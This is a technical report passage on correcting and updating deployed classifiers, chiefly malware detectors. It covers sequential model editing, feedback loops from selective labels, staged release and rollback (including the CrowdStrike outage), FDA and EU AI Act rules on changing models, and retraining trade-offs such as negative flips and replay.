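The result doesn't depend on the order in which the reports arrived. If the problem has no solution, either some labels are wrong or the final layer cannot separate the files.

Stored labels can become outdated. For example, a program that was harmless in March may contain malicious code by June. In *Case as Judge*, when the moderation policy changes, software searches for stored cases the change may affect, and moderators update the labels on those cases. A malware vendor would need a similar review whenever attackers compromise a publisher.

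### Hundreds or thousands of edits

Much of the evidence on accumulating corrections comes from language models, in which researchers change one fact after another by editing the weights. *MEMOIR* (2025) and *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether old edits survive new ones. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did the same for models that also process images. Three other studies also measured damage to general abilities: *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

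Several of them used MEMIT, a standard editing method, or AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to directions that should leave existing knowledge alone.

| Study and method | Edits | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, two fine-tuning methods | 250 | Accuracy fell to nearly zero |
| Gu and colleagues, AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 | Up to 500 | 98% success on the newest edits, 73% on earlier ones |
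| *MEMOIR*, AlphaEdit on Llama 3 | 1,000 | Accuracy on the first 100 edits fell to 71%, compared with about 90% for MEMOIR's own method |
| Anand, five combinations of model and method | 1,000 | Three fell to the level of guessing on a general-knowledge test, one of them from 62.75% to 27.5% |
| *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, MEMIT on Llama 3 | 2,000 | Stable in the early rounds, then almost total collapse after about 1,000 edits |
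| Liu and colleagues, their own method on Qwen3 | 10,000 | Edit success fell from 98.8% after the first 1,000 edits to 91.3%, and general knowledge from 72.5% to 70.5% |

The number of edits a model can withstand varies so much between studies that none of these figures can serve as a safe limit. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that most methods it tested failed only beyond 5,000 edits. The collapse after round 10 in the MEMIT experiment shows that hundreds of successful edits don't guarantee that the next hundred will be safe.

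In Anand's experiments, edit success stayed at 100% even in the models that scored no better than chance on the general-knowledge test, so replaying the edits wouldn't have revealed the worst damage. Engineers therefore need to replay past corrections and also test the model on unrelated inputs.

Fine-tuning can damage a model without changing its accuracy. One cautious fine-tuning method left the general-knowledge score unchanged at 62.75%, but the model became worse at deciding when to rely on a retrieved document that contradicted its own knowledge. Among the quarter of these decisions in which it was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. A malware detector's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% also depends on how it ranks its highest-scoring inputs, so similar damage could lower the TPR while barely changing accuracy.

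The order of edits also matters. Anand made the same 1,000 edits to one model in three different orders, and the measured harm varied more than threefold. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) also found that order matters when researchers erase knowledge from small language models, and that some of the erased knowledge returned after later edits.

Liu and colleagues removed this dependence on order by making each new edit produce the same weights as one joint calculation of all edits so far. For each edit i, let kᵢ be the input to the edited layer and rᵢ the difference between the desired output and the original one. The total change to the original weights is

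Δ = B·A⁻¹, where A = λ₁Σkᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and B = λ₁Σrᵢkᵢᵀ

The matrix K₀ contains inputs that represent existing knowledge, and λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the method favours new edits over old knowledge. Each edit adds one term to A and one to B, so the software doesn't have to store every past edit. In the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number if it only protects them. The joint solution keeps this growth below a fixed limit. The equivalence is exact only when edits to one layer do not change the targets for another, and rounding errors can still accumulate.

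Despite its high success rate, the method often changed the model's answers to unrelated questions. On the same set of facts, its score for preserving those answers was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. On a second set, it was about 37%. The method is stable, but it changes too many unrelated answers to be suitable for a malware detector.

These numbers do not apply directly to classifiers. A customer may need only a few final-layer updates, far fewer than the thousands in some of these experiments, but a final layer has much less capacity. With 128 weights, it can always satisfy 128 corrections whose feature vectors are linearly independent, though perhaps only through very large changes, and a 129th may be impossible. All corrections to a malware detector also change the same score, whereas edits to a language model usually concern different answers. Three findings probably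 do apply to classifiers. Collapse can be sudden, successful edits can hide it, and solving for all corrections jointly is safer than applying them one after another.

The comparison is closer for safety classifiers that are themselves language models. However, in Rapid Response, developers train on many examples at once, including harmless requests, which is more like making all the corrections together than making a long series of single edits.

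Storing corrections outside the weights avoids much of the damage that builds up as corrections accumulate. In the phone system that Paramonov and colleagues tested on food photographs, 0.237% of previously correct answers became wrong after ten corrections per class and 0.870% after 50, while the share of mistakes fixed rose from 91.0% to 96.4%. These losses are small but grow steadily, and this is the most direct evidence here about a classifier. The usual drawback is that stored corrections carry over poorly to related cases. *UniEdit* (2025) reports this for GRACE, which stores edits to a language model separately and retrieves them when needed. GRACE's performance hardly changed after many edits, but it did little better on related questions than the unedited model.

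### Labels shaped by the classifier's own decisions

Even honest, accurate reports can be a biased sample of a detector's errors. Customers notice when a detector blocks a program they need, but a missed malicious file may cause no visible trouble for months. Reports therefore tend to make a detector more lenient, even if it misses as much malware as before.

Pinterest's classifier either passes an item or sends it to human reviewers. The reviewers label nearly all the items sent to them, but only a sample of those that passed. Gao and colleagues warn that retraining on these labels without adjustment can reinforce the classifier's blind spots.

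The remedy is to record where each label came from and how likely the item was to be labelled. Suppose a classifier passes a million items, and auditors check a random 1% and find five harmful ones. Each represents 100 items, so the classifier probably missed about 500. If reviewers confirmed 1,500 harmful items among those it flagged, the estimated miss rate is 500/2,000, or 25%. Counting the labels without weighting them would give 5/1,505, or 0.3%. Because the estimate rests on five items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, but even 10% is about 30 times the unweighted figure.

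Gao and colleagues used such weighted estimates to compare ways of choosing data for monthly retraining. Over six months of past data, a mixture of representative, uncertain and recent examples gave an average miss rate of 13.29%, compared with 17.73% for a representative random sample. These figures assume that the lower-scoring half of items passes without review.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining can go badly wrong when labels exist only for accepted cases. In its example, put in terms of loans, all applicants would repay. The feature x is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. The model estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where the weight θ lies between 0 and a maximum B, and the lender accepts applicants for whom θx ≥ 0.

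If every applicant had a label, the best weight would be 0, which gives both groups a repayment probability of 50%. But if the lender starts with any positive weight, only the second group gets loans. Those applicants all repay, so retraining raises the weight θ to its maximum, and nothing in the data contradicts it. With B = 5, the model then gives the rejected 90% a repayment probability of 0.7%, although all of them would repay. Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to assume a range of possible labels for the rejected cases and train against the worst case in that range.

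A classifier can also reinforce its errors if it learns from its own predictions, which is sometimes done when true labels arrive late. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes this problem in DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself in this way. When later researchers tested DroidEvolver with a realistic share of malware, its performance dropped suddenly and severely, an effect known as self-poisoning. The ADAPT method reduces the risk by keeping the original labelled files in the training data and setting separate confidence thresholds for malicious and harmless files. It did better than competing methods on five malware collections, but it still relies on confident predictions usually being right.

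Acting on a correct alarm can make it look false. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond and prevent it, the patient's record appears to show a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated such interventions and found that a model's measured AUC fell sharply although its true performance had not changed. Engineers who trusted that measurement might apply corrections to a model that was working well.

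Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it look correct. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* discusses tests that predict a poor outcome for patients with brain injuries. If doctors limit treatment because of the prediction, the poor outcome that follows appears to confirm it, and the error enters the data for the next version of the test. If a malware detector blocks a malicious program before it does any damage, the lack of damage may look like evidence of a false alarm, and if it blocks a harmless program, nobody sees that program run safely. Analysts should therefore label a blocked file by examining it or running it in a sandbox, not by what happened on the customer's machine after the block.

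## Releasing a correction: staging, rollback and legal duties

A correction can pass every test on known files and still cause problems after release, because customers open files that no test set contains and other parts of the product react to the changed verdicts. Engineers can limit the damage by releasing the correction in stages and deciding beforehand what would make them stop.

### From silent running to full release

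First, the corrected version runs beside the old one. Both score every file, but the product acts only on the old version's verdict. The engineer logs every disagreement, and an analyst examines those files, starting with the ones that only the old version flags. Sophos tests entire new models this way before release.

Silent running delays a correction, and speed is the correction's main advantage. For a change to the final layer, the engineer can avoid much of the delay by rescoring recent files, if the product has stored their feature vectors. At a site that handles 10,000 files a day, rescoring the last 30 days with a layer of 128 weights takes about 38 million multiplications, which a desktop computer finishes in well under a second. Some live running is still worthwhile because rescoring doesn't cover software that arrives later. In the meantime, an exception for the reported file's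 hash can stop the original alarm.

Silent running can't show whether users will complain about the new verdicts or how those verdicts will affect later stages of the product, because the old version still makes the decisions. The next step is therefore to let the corrected version handle a small share of real traffic. The vendor should assign whole machines or accounts to it, not individual files or requests. Otherwise the product might block a document in the morning and allow it in the afternoon, and an attacker could resend a request to a safety classifier until it reached the more lenient version.

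Suppose the trial machines handle 10,000 harmless files a day at an FPR of 0.1%, or about ten false alarms a day. The engineer decides in advance to stop the release if there are 20 or more in a day. If the correction leaves the FPR unchanged, chance alone will produce such a day about once in 290 days. If the FPR doubles, the engineer will stop the release on the first day slightly more than half the time, and if it triples, about 98% of the time. A larger trial group would reveal smaller changes, but a failure would affect more customers.

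A drop in malware alerts may mean fewer false alarms, lost detections or both, as with the 85% fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks. A sharp drop should therefore also stop the rollout until somebody has explained it.

| Signal | When it appears | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and failed scans | Within minutes | Software faults |
| Verdicts on known malware that testers send through trial machines | Within hours | Lost detections of familiar malware |
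| Alert volume | Hours to days | New false alarms, or a fall that needs explaining |
| Customer complaints | Days | False alarms in programs that people need |
| Malware found on customers' machines | Weeks to months | Lost detections of unfamiliar malware |

The vendor can get some of the late evidence sooner by rescanning the files that the corrected version passed but the old version would have flagged. If it does this a month after release, antivirus engines will have had time to recognise new malware, and the rescan can find missed malware that no customer has noticed.

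When a correction makes a classifier stricter to close a known bypass, as Anthropic's did when it returned Fable 5 to service in July 2026, a slow release leaves the bypass open for everyone outside the trial group. New false alarms also appear quickly, so a vendor may reasonably shorten the trial to a few hours. It should still check for crashes before releasing the correction to everyone.

### Going back, and keeping a record

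A fast rollback requires the old threshold as well as the old weights. In the earlier worked example, the vendor lowered the threshold from 0 to −0.5 after the correction to recover a missed detection. If an engineer later restores the old weights but not the old threshold, the detector will flag every harmless file that the old weights score between −0.5 and 0. It is safer to store the weights, the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs as one version, and to practise restoring it.

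Removing one correction from the middle of a series is harder. The final-layer weights are the original weights plus every later change, so an engineer can subtract the seventh correction and keep the eighth. But the algorithm calculated the eighth with the seventh in place, so without the seventh, the eighth may no longer clear its file. The engineer should start again from the original weights, recalculating and applying the remaining corrections in order.

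Rolling back also does not remove malware that the faulty version let through or restore harmless files that it quarantined. The team can use a log of the files on which the two versions disagreed to find which ones to scan again or release.

Every correction also needs an owner, a reason and an expiry date. The record should identify the reported file, the evidence for its label, the people who requested and approved the change, and the test results. Without an expiry date, a correction may well become permanent by default, like many of the exclusions in the SigmaHQ rules. When the date arrives, the owner should test whether the correction is still needed. If the software deleted it automatically, the old false alarm could return without warning.

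### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices around the world (The Hacker News, 2024). The cause was a software fault, not a classifier error, and the update did not change CrowdStrike's AI models. The incident still shows how a quick correction can do more harm than the problem it addresses, because CrowdStrike's process for small, urgent updates was less careful than its process for large releases.

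CrowdStrike released its main software, including its AI models, first to its own employees, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. It also sent out frequent files of detection rules, which the installed software applied. It did not release these files in stages, and customers received them even if they had chosen to stay on an older version of the main software.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the company's rules and the software on customers' machines. A type of rule introduced in February 2024 could check 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the early rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never read it. One of two new rules released on 19 July required a particular value there. When the software looked for that value, it read past the end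 of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

Several tests could have found the mismatch. The developers' automated tests used 12 cases, all of which accepted anything in the 21st position. A stress test in March did not expose the fault either. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked the new rules before release, but it was also written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. By July, four earlier rules of the same type had worked without trouble, and CrowdStrike cites this record as one reason it released the new ones.

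The company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The withdrawal protected machines that connected later, but it could not by itself repair those that had already crashed. It took ten days for the number of Windows machines online to return to about 99% of its usual level.

CrowdStrike then made several changes:

- Its build tools now check that the number of values matches, and the software on customers' machines no longer reads past the end of the list.
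- Developers must test each position with a specific value, and every new rule goes through testing, not only the first of its type.
- New rules go to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups. After each step, the company collects data for a while before it continues or withdraws the rule.
- Customers can choose where and when they receive new rules.

CrowdStrike says staged release should limit sudden increases in false positives as well as crashes. If the company had first sent the rule to 1% of machines and waited for their reports, about 99% of the affected machines would have been spared. Staging would be less effective against missed malware, because machines don't report malware they fail to detect.

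A change of 128 weights can alter as many verdicts as a new model, but a vendor that tests its quarterly model thoroughly may be tempted to release the change as if it were only data. Earlier successful corrections are also weak evidence that the next one will work if it affects something they did not, as when four corrections for accounting documents are followed by one for an installer.

### Changes agreed in advance with the FDA

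In some fields, the law also restricts how a company may change a classifier after release. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device, including software that counts as one. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes, a 2022 law created an exception that lets the manufacturer make changes without a new application if they are in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised.

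The FDA's current nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, their likely effects, and the methods for developing, testing and releasing them. Under the December 2024 version, the manufacturer should propose only a limited number of specific changes, and state how often it expects to make them and whether people or software will carry them out. For each change, it should also explain how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users.

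The manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails them for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, which would reveal the slow accumulation of losses that concerned Raff and colleagues. The agency also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version.

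One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles a false-positive correction. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity (the true-positive rate) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained model meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan did not include it.

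The size of the margin largely determines how useful such a plan is. The correction in the earlier paired comparison would pass with a margin of two percentage points and fail with a margin of one.

The FDA allows plans to include site-specific changes, which it calls local adaptations. The device may change for one hospital, care unit or even patient if the plan explains which local conditions justify this. The labelling should then describe the version in use at that site. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August 2025 guidance still permits such adaptations. However, the plan belongs to the manufacturer, so it does not authorise a hospital to edit the model as it likes.

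A plan could describe a type of correction, the part of the model it may change and the tests it must pass, although it cannot list specific false alarms in advance. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept an update based on a single reported case, and the published examples involve retraining on larger collections of data. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, made under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) as the original. Before release, the manufacturer also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one for particular groups of patients.

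Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of 794 (5.4%) AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Of these plans, 72% covered all four elements that the researchers looked for. The researchers did not identify the reasons for the low uptake. Some manufacturers may not expect to change their models often enough to justify the work.

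### Adjusting a prediction model for one hospital

In medicine, recalibration usually means adjusting a model's predicted probabilities to match the outcomes observed at a site. This moves a threshold only indirectly. Recalibration is sometimes enough, and it needs far less data than refitting, which estimates all the model's weights again.

Suppose a model gives 800 of a hospital's patients a 10% risk of deteriorating and another 200 a 40% risk. It therefore predicts 80 + 80 = 160 cases, but only 72 occur. The simplest form of recalibration multiplies every patient's odds by the same number c:

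p′/(1 − p′) = c × p/(1 − p)

With c = 3/8, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:24 in the first group (a risk of 4%) and from 2:3 to 1:4 in the second (a risk of 20%). The model now predicts 32 + 40 = 72 cases. Whether the correction is good depends on how the actual cases were split between the two groups.

| Patients | Original prediction | After recalibration | Hospital A, actual cases | Hospital B, actual cases |
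|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 at lower predicted risk | 80 | 32 | 32 | 60 |
| 200 at higher predicted risk | 80 | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Total | 160 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

At hospital A, multiplying the odds by a single number has corrected the model. Refitting its 20 weights from 72 cases would leave fewer than four cases per weight, when a common rule of thumb is at least ten, so the new weights could easily reflect chance. At hospital B, the total is also right after recalibration, but the predictions for both groups are wrong. The patients classed as high-risk deteriorated slightly less often than the others, at 6% compared with 7.5%. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same number doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same. Hospital B needs to refit the model, probably with data from other hospitals as well, or stop using it.

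Recalibration also affects alerts. If the software alerts staff when the predicted risk exceeds 30%, it raises 200 alerts before the adjustment and none afterwards, even at hospital A. Whoever adjusts the probabilities has to choose the alert threshold again, and a change control plan that permits either change should cover both.

### Modifications under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. Most malware detectors probably fall outside these requirements. The Act classifies safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from that category.

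The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

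For systems that continue to learn after release, the European Commission's *Article 43* does not treat changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so the exemption does not obviously cover a correction that an engineer makes by hand. But if the provider foresees such a correction in the first assessment, it falls outside the general definition of a substantial modification.

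*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must describe future changes. Technical standards may eventually help, but they are late. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

A deployer that corrects a classifier itself may legally become its provider. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways this can happen: the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) advises companies to work out in advance which modifications would bring new obligations.

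Suppose an employer finds that its screening software keeps rejecting applicants with a particular foreign qualification. If the vendor's conformity assessment covers local corrections within stated limits, and the employer stays within them, the employer should remain a deployer. If it retrains the final layer on its own initiative and accuracy falls below the level the assessment relied on, it probably becomes the provider of the modified system and would need its own conformity assessment and technical documentation. That is a heavy burden for correcting one error, so the employer would do better to report the problem and ask the vendor to include such corrections in its plan.

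Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops that remain. The screening software would create such a loop if it learned only from the people the employer hired, just as the lender in the earlier example had data only on accepted applicants.

These requirements do not apply yet because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

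Medical devices must also comply with separate EU rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that an update may require a new assessment under those rules too, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell models that never change. A reform proposed in December 2025 would introduce change control plans similar to the FDA's. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but object that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and manufacturers of innovative systems often cannot anticipate them. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators from several countries, has finalised principles for adopting these plans.

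High-risk systems on the market before the postponed dates are exempt from the Act's requirements until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software. Those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Resetting a threshold is unlikely to count as a significant design change, but replacing a decision-tree model with a neural network so that customers can correct it might, and that could bring the whole system under the Act's requirements.

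## Periodic retraining compared, and the return to the shared model

A vendor that replaces its decision-tree model with an adaptable network for a customer also has to decide how long the customer should keep the network. That depends on which errors the next retrained model corrects and which new ones it introduces.

### Which errors suit which method

| | Local correction | Retraining the shared model |
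|---|---|---|
| Delay | Immediate, apart from testing | Usually a month to a quarter |
| Data needed | One labelled file and a test set | The full training set and enough new labelled files |
| Privacy | Files can stay at the site | Customers send files, or the vendor finds similar ones |
| Computing cost | Negligible | Grows with the training set |
| Breadth of the fix | Similar files at one site | All customers, including those who reported nothing |
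| Testing | Each corrected copy needs its own test | One test covers everyone, but any verdict may change |
| Support | One version per corrected site | One version |

Suppose an update to an accounting package causes a burst of false alarms at one of a vendor's 100 customers. A local correction suits this case, because the other 99 gain nothing from a change and could lose detections. If a new compiler causes false alarms at 60 of the customers, the vendor would need 60 local corrections, each with its own lost detections, and the next customer to use the compiler would have the same problem. The vendor should retrain the shared model instead. It should also retrain for a new malware family, which threatens every customer.

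Supporting many copies takes mostly staff time. If 50 customers have corrected copies that differ only in the final layer, the vendor can compute the feature vectors of 300,000 test files once and score them with all 50 layers. The scoring takes about 1.9 billion multiplications, or a few seconds. But when a customer reports missed malware, support staff have to find out which weights, threshold and corrections were in use before they can reproduce the error.

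Labelling limits retraining more than computing power does. The testing institute AV-TEST counts about 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. According to *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026), an analyst can review about 80 samples a day, so labelling one day's new programs by hand would take more than 5,600 analysts. One customer's unusual spreadsheets may never be labelled.

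Vendors can also retrain when the data changes instead of on fixed dates. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared the two approaches on five families of Android malware. They sorted each family by date into batches of 50 files. One trigger measured how clearly neighbouring batches formed clusters and started retraining when that changed sharply. A neural network averaged 82.5% accuracy without retraining and 96.7% when retrained on every batch. Retraining only when the trigger fired gave 94.8%, with about 58% fewer training runs than retraining on every batch.

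These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tuned their classifiers on the test files. The classifiers also only distinguished between malware families, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. In any case, a burst at one site would barely affect a trigger based on a vendor's pooled files.

### Retrained models lose old detections

Any retrained model can have negative flips, including malware that only the previous version caught, even though the vendor tests the new model thoroughly and uses far more data than any customer has. Ghiani and colleagues measured how often negative flips occur when a vendor updates an Android detector repeatedly.

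The researchers used two collections of harmless and malicious apps: ELSA, with 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the larger TESSERACT, with apps from 2014 to 2018. They divided each collection into three-month periods, trained a detector on the first period and updated it on each later one. After every update, they compared the new version with the previous one on test apps from past and current periods, and separately on apps from current and future periods.

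The simplest update trained the existing model further on new apps only. Another used all the apps collected so far. A third used new apps but added a penalty for departing from the old model's scores, a method called positive-congruent training (PCT):

total loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ (α + β·cᵢ) × ½|f(xᵢ) − f_old(xᵢ)|²

Here cᵢ is 1 if the old model classified app i correctly and 0 otherwise. The table gives the negative flip rate for malware, with the TPR in brackets.

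| Test | New apps only | All apps so far | New apps with PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA, past and current | 3.17% (84.0%) | 1.16% (87.1%) | 1.05% (83.7%) |
| TESSERACT, past and current | 2.92% (84.9%) | 0.54% (92.3%) | 1.75% (81.3%) |
| ELSA, current and future | 3.08% (79.3%) | 1.46% (80.5%) | 0.84% (78.5%) |
| TESSERACT, current and future | 2.09% (70.8%) | 1.04% (71.1%) | 0.76% (61.9%) |
| ELSA, with a deeper network | 7.08% (76.3%) | 2.91% (85.2%) | 3.35% (63.9%) |

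Training on all the data gave the highest TPR in every test, but with each update the classifier still stopped detecting between 0.5% and 2.9% of the malware. Ghiani and colleagues continued training from the existing weights even when they used all the data. A model trained from scratch might miss more of the malware that the old one detected, as it did in Kozak and colleagues' experiment.

PCT reduced the flips but sometimes greatly weakened detection. On future TESSERACT apps, it prevented about 130 flips per 10,000 malicious apps at each update, but the resulting detector missed about 890 more per 10,000 overall. One likely reason is that the penalty also preserves many of the old model's mistakes. With the researchers' settings of α = 1 and β = 0.5, its weight is 1.5 where the old model was right and still 1 where it was wrong.

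On ELSA the trade-off was much better, with about 210 fewer flips per 10,000 past and current malicious apps and about 30 more misses. However, Ghiani and colleagues did not compare the versions at the same FPR. PCT generally raised precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and lowered the TPR, so some of the difference may only reflect a stricter threshold. They conclude that preventing flips is most useful where the return of an old threat would do serious harm, and less useful where malware soon becomes obsolete.

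Updates that add categories cause more flips, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), and they can affect inputs that the old model classified with high confidence. Ghiani and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise 100 malware families, adding ten at a time. An average of 1.5% of the test apps flipped at each update when the classifier was trained on all the data, compared with 18.9% under the worst continual-learning method.

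A vendor can find many of the vulnerable files before it retrains. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) describes training one extra model on a random resample of the same data and listing the inputs on which the two models disagree. On eight chemistry datasets, these disagreements predicted which answers would change on retraining better than a single model's uncertainty did. For malware, the vendor could write signatures for the important files on the list, although a signature may fail when an attacker modifies the file.

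### Replaying old files

Training only on new files takes less computation, but it makes the classifier less accurate on older files, a problem called forgetting. Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) point out in *MADAR* that attackers can exploit this by resending old malware. They measured forgetting by training one network on Windows files from 2018, one month at a time, and another on Android apps from 2008 to 2016, one year at a time.

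They then tested replay, which mixes some old files into each round of training. A random sample may leave out small malware families, and files within one family can differ widely. Their method therefore gives each family a share of the sample in proportion to its size, and fills half of that share with typical files and half with outliers. It finds the outliers with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. Unusual files end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones.

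The table shows the average accuracy on all periods learned so far.

| Old files replayed | Windows, chosen | Windows, random | Android, chosen | Android, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 93.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 1,000 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 94.1% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| 50,000 | 95.4% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 200,000 | 96.0% | 95.9% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| All, more than 670,000 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

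Without replay, the error rate on Windows files was 6.9%, nearly twice the 3.6% with full retraining. Replaying 50,000 files recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy for Windows and 86% for Android. Selecting the replayed files carefully helped most when the sample was small. With 50,000 files or more, a random sample did about as well.

Replay in this form reduces training time but not storage, because the algorithm selects its sample from a pool that keeps every earlier file. TPR at an FPR of 0.1% may also have fallen even though accuracy recovered.

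Some newer methods need no old files at all. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, train the network on new files and then mix its weights with the previous version's, layer by layer:

final weights = (1 − λ) × old weights + λ × new weights

Layers that changed most get a smaller λ, so they keep more of their old values. When the researchers repeatedly added malware families, this method averaged 66.3% accuracy on Windows files, compared with 22.9% for training on new files only and 88.5% for full retraining. This is a large gain for a vendor that isn't allowed to keep customers' files, but a vendor that can keep them should still replay them.

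Replay also retrains the classifier on any wrong labels in the stored files. Amalapuram and colleagues therefore wait for a fixed period before adding new samples to the store, so that their labels have time to settle. A customer's store of corrected files can also contain wrong labels, so rechecking each label after a month would be a sensible precaution.

### Starting with one model and switching to another

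Raff and colleagues designed a system that combines the two approaches. Most customers never encounter a hard false positive, so they should keep the tree model, which catches 99.65% of malicious documents, compared with about 58% for the adaptable network. The system works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the tree model.
2. When an analyst finds that an alert was false, the software estimates how much damage a correction would do to the adaptable network. If the damage exceeds a set limit, an expert examines the file.
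3. Otherwise, the site switches to the adaptable network and corrects it.
4. The software stores the file in a database at the site.
5. When the vendor releases a new tree model, the software runs it on every file in the database. The site returns to the tree model only if it passes them all. Until then, the customer keeps using and correcting the network.

Switching models clears some false alarms by itself, since the network flagged only 34 of the 58 macro documents before any correction. For the other 24, the software only has to store the file.

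Raff and colleagues proposed the return rule but did not test it with a later tree model. The network needed only two or three corrections on average to stop flagging all 58 documents, so the database might hold only a handful of them. A new tree model could satisfy the rule by passing those few and still flag most of the rest. The site can prevent this by running the tree model silently after the switch and storing every harmless document it flags.

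A larger database creates the opposite problem. If the database holds 20 unrelated files and a new tree model has a 95% chance of passing each one, the model will pass them all only about 36% of the time. If an analyst has stored a malicious document as harmless, a good tree model should flag it, so that one mislabelled file can block the return indefinitely. Files from programs the company no longer uses can also keep it on the weaker network for no benefit.

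The site should therefore remove outdated entries and have an expert examine any file that several new models flag. It could also accept a few remaining false alarms if the new model catches much more malware. The original rule covers only false positives, but retraining also loses old detections, so the site should run each new tree model on malware the site has caught before.

The database remains useful after the site returns to the shared model. If a later tree model causes new false alarms, the site can switch back to its corrected network. If the vendor has retrained the network's earlier layers in the meantime, the old final-layer weights will no longer work with them, but the software can use the stored files to redo the corrections.

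A company with one safety classifier for all users has no local copy to return from, but it can apply a similar test. Each retrained classifier should still block reported bypasses and allow the harmless requests that users complained were blocked.

### Running both models

Raff and colleagues also suggest keeping both models active and issuing a lower-priority alert when they disagree. Developers in other fields have tried related arrangements. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions methods that keep the old model after an update and, for each input, choose between the two models' predictions or combine them.

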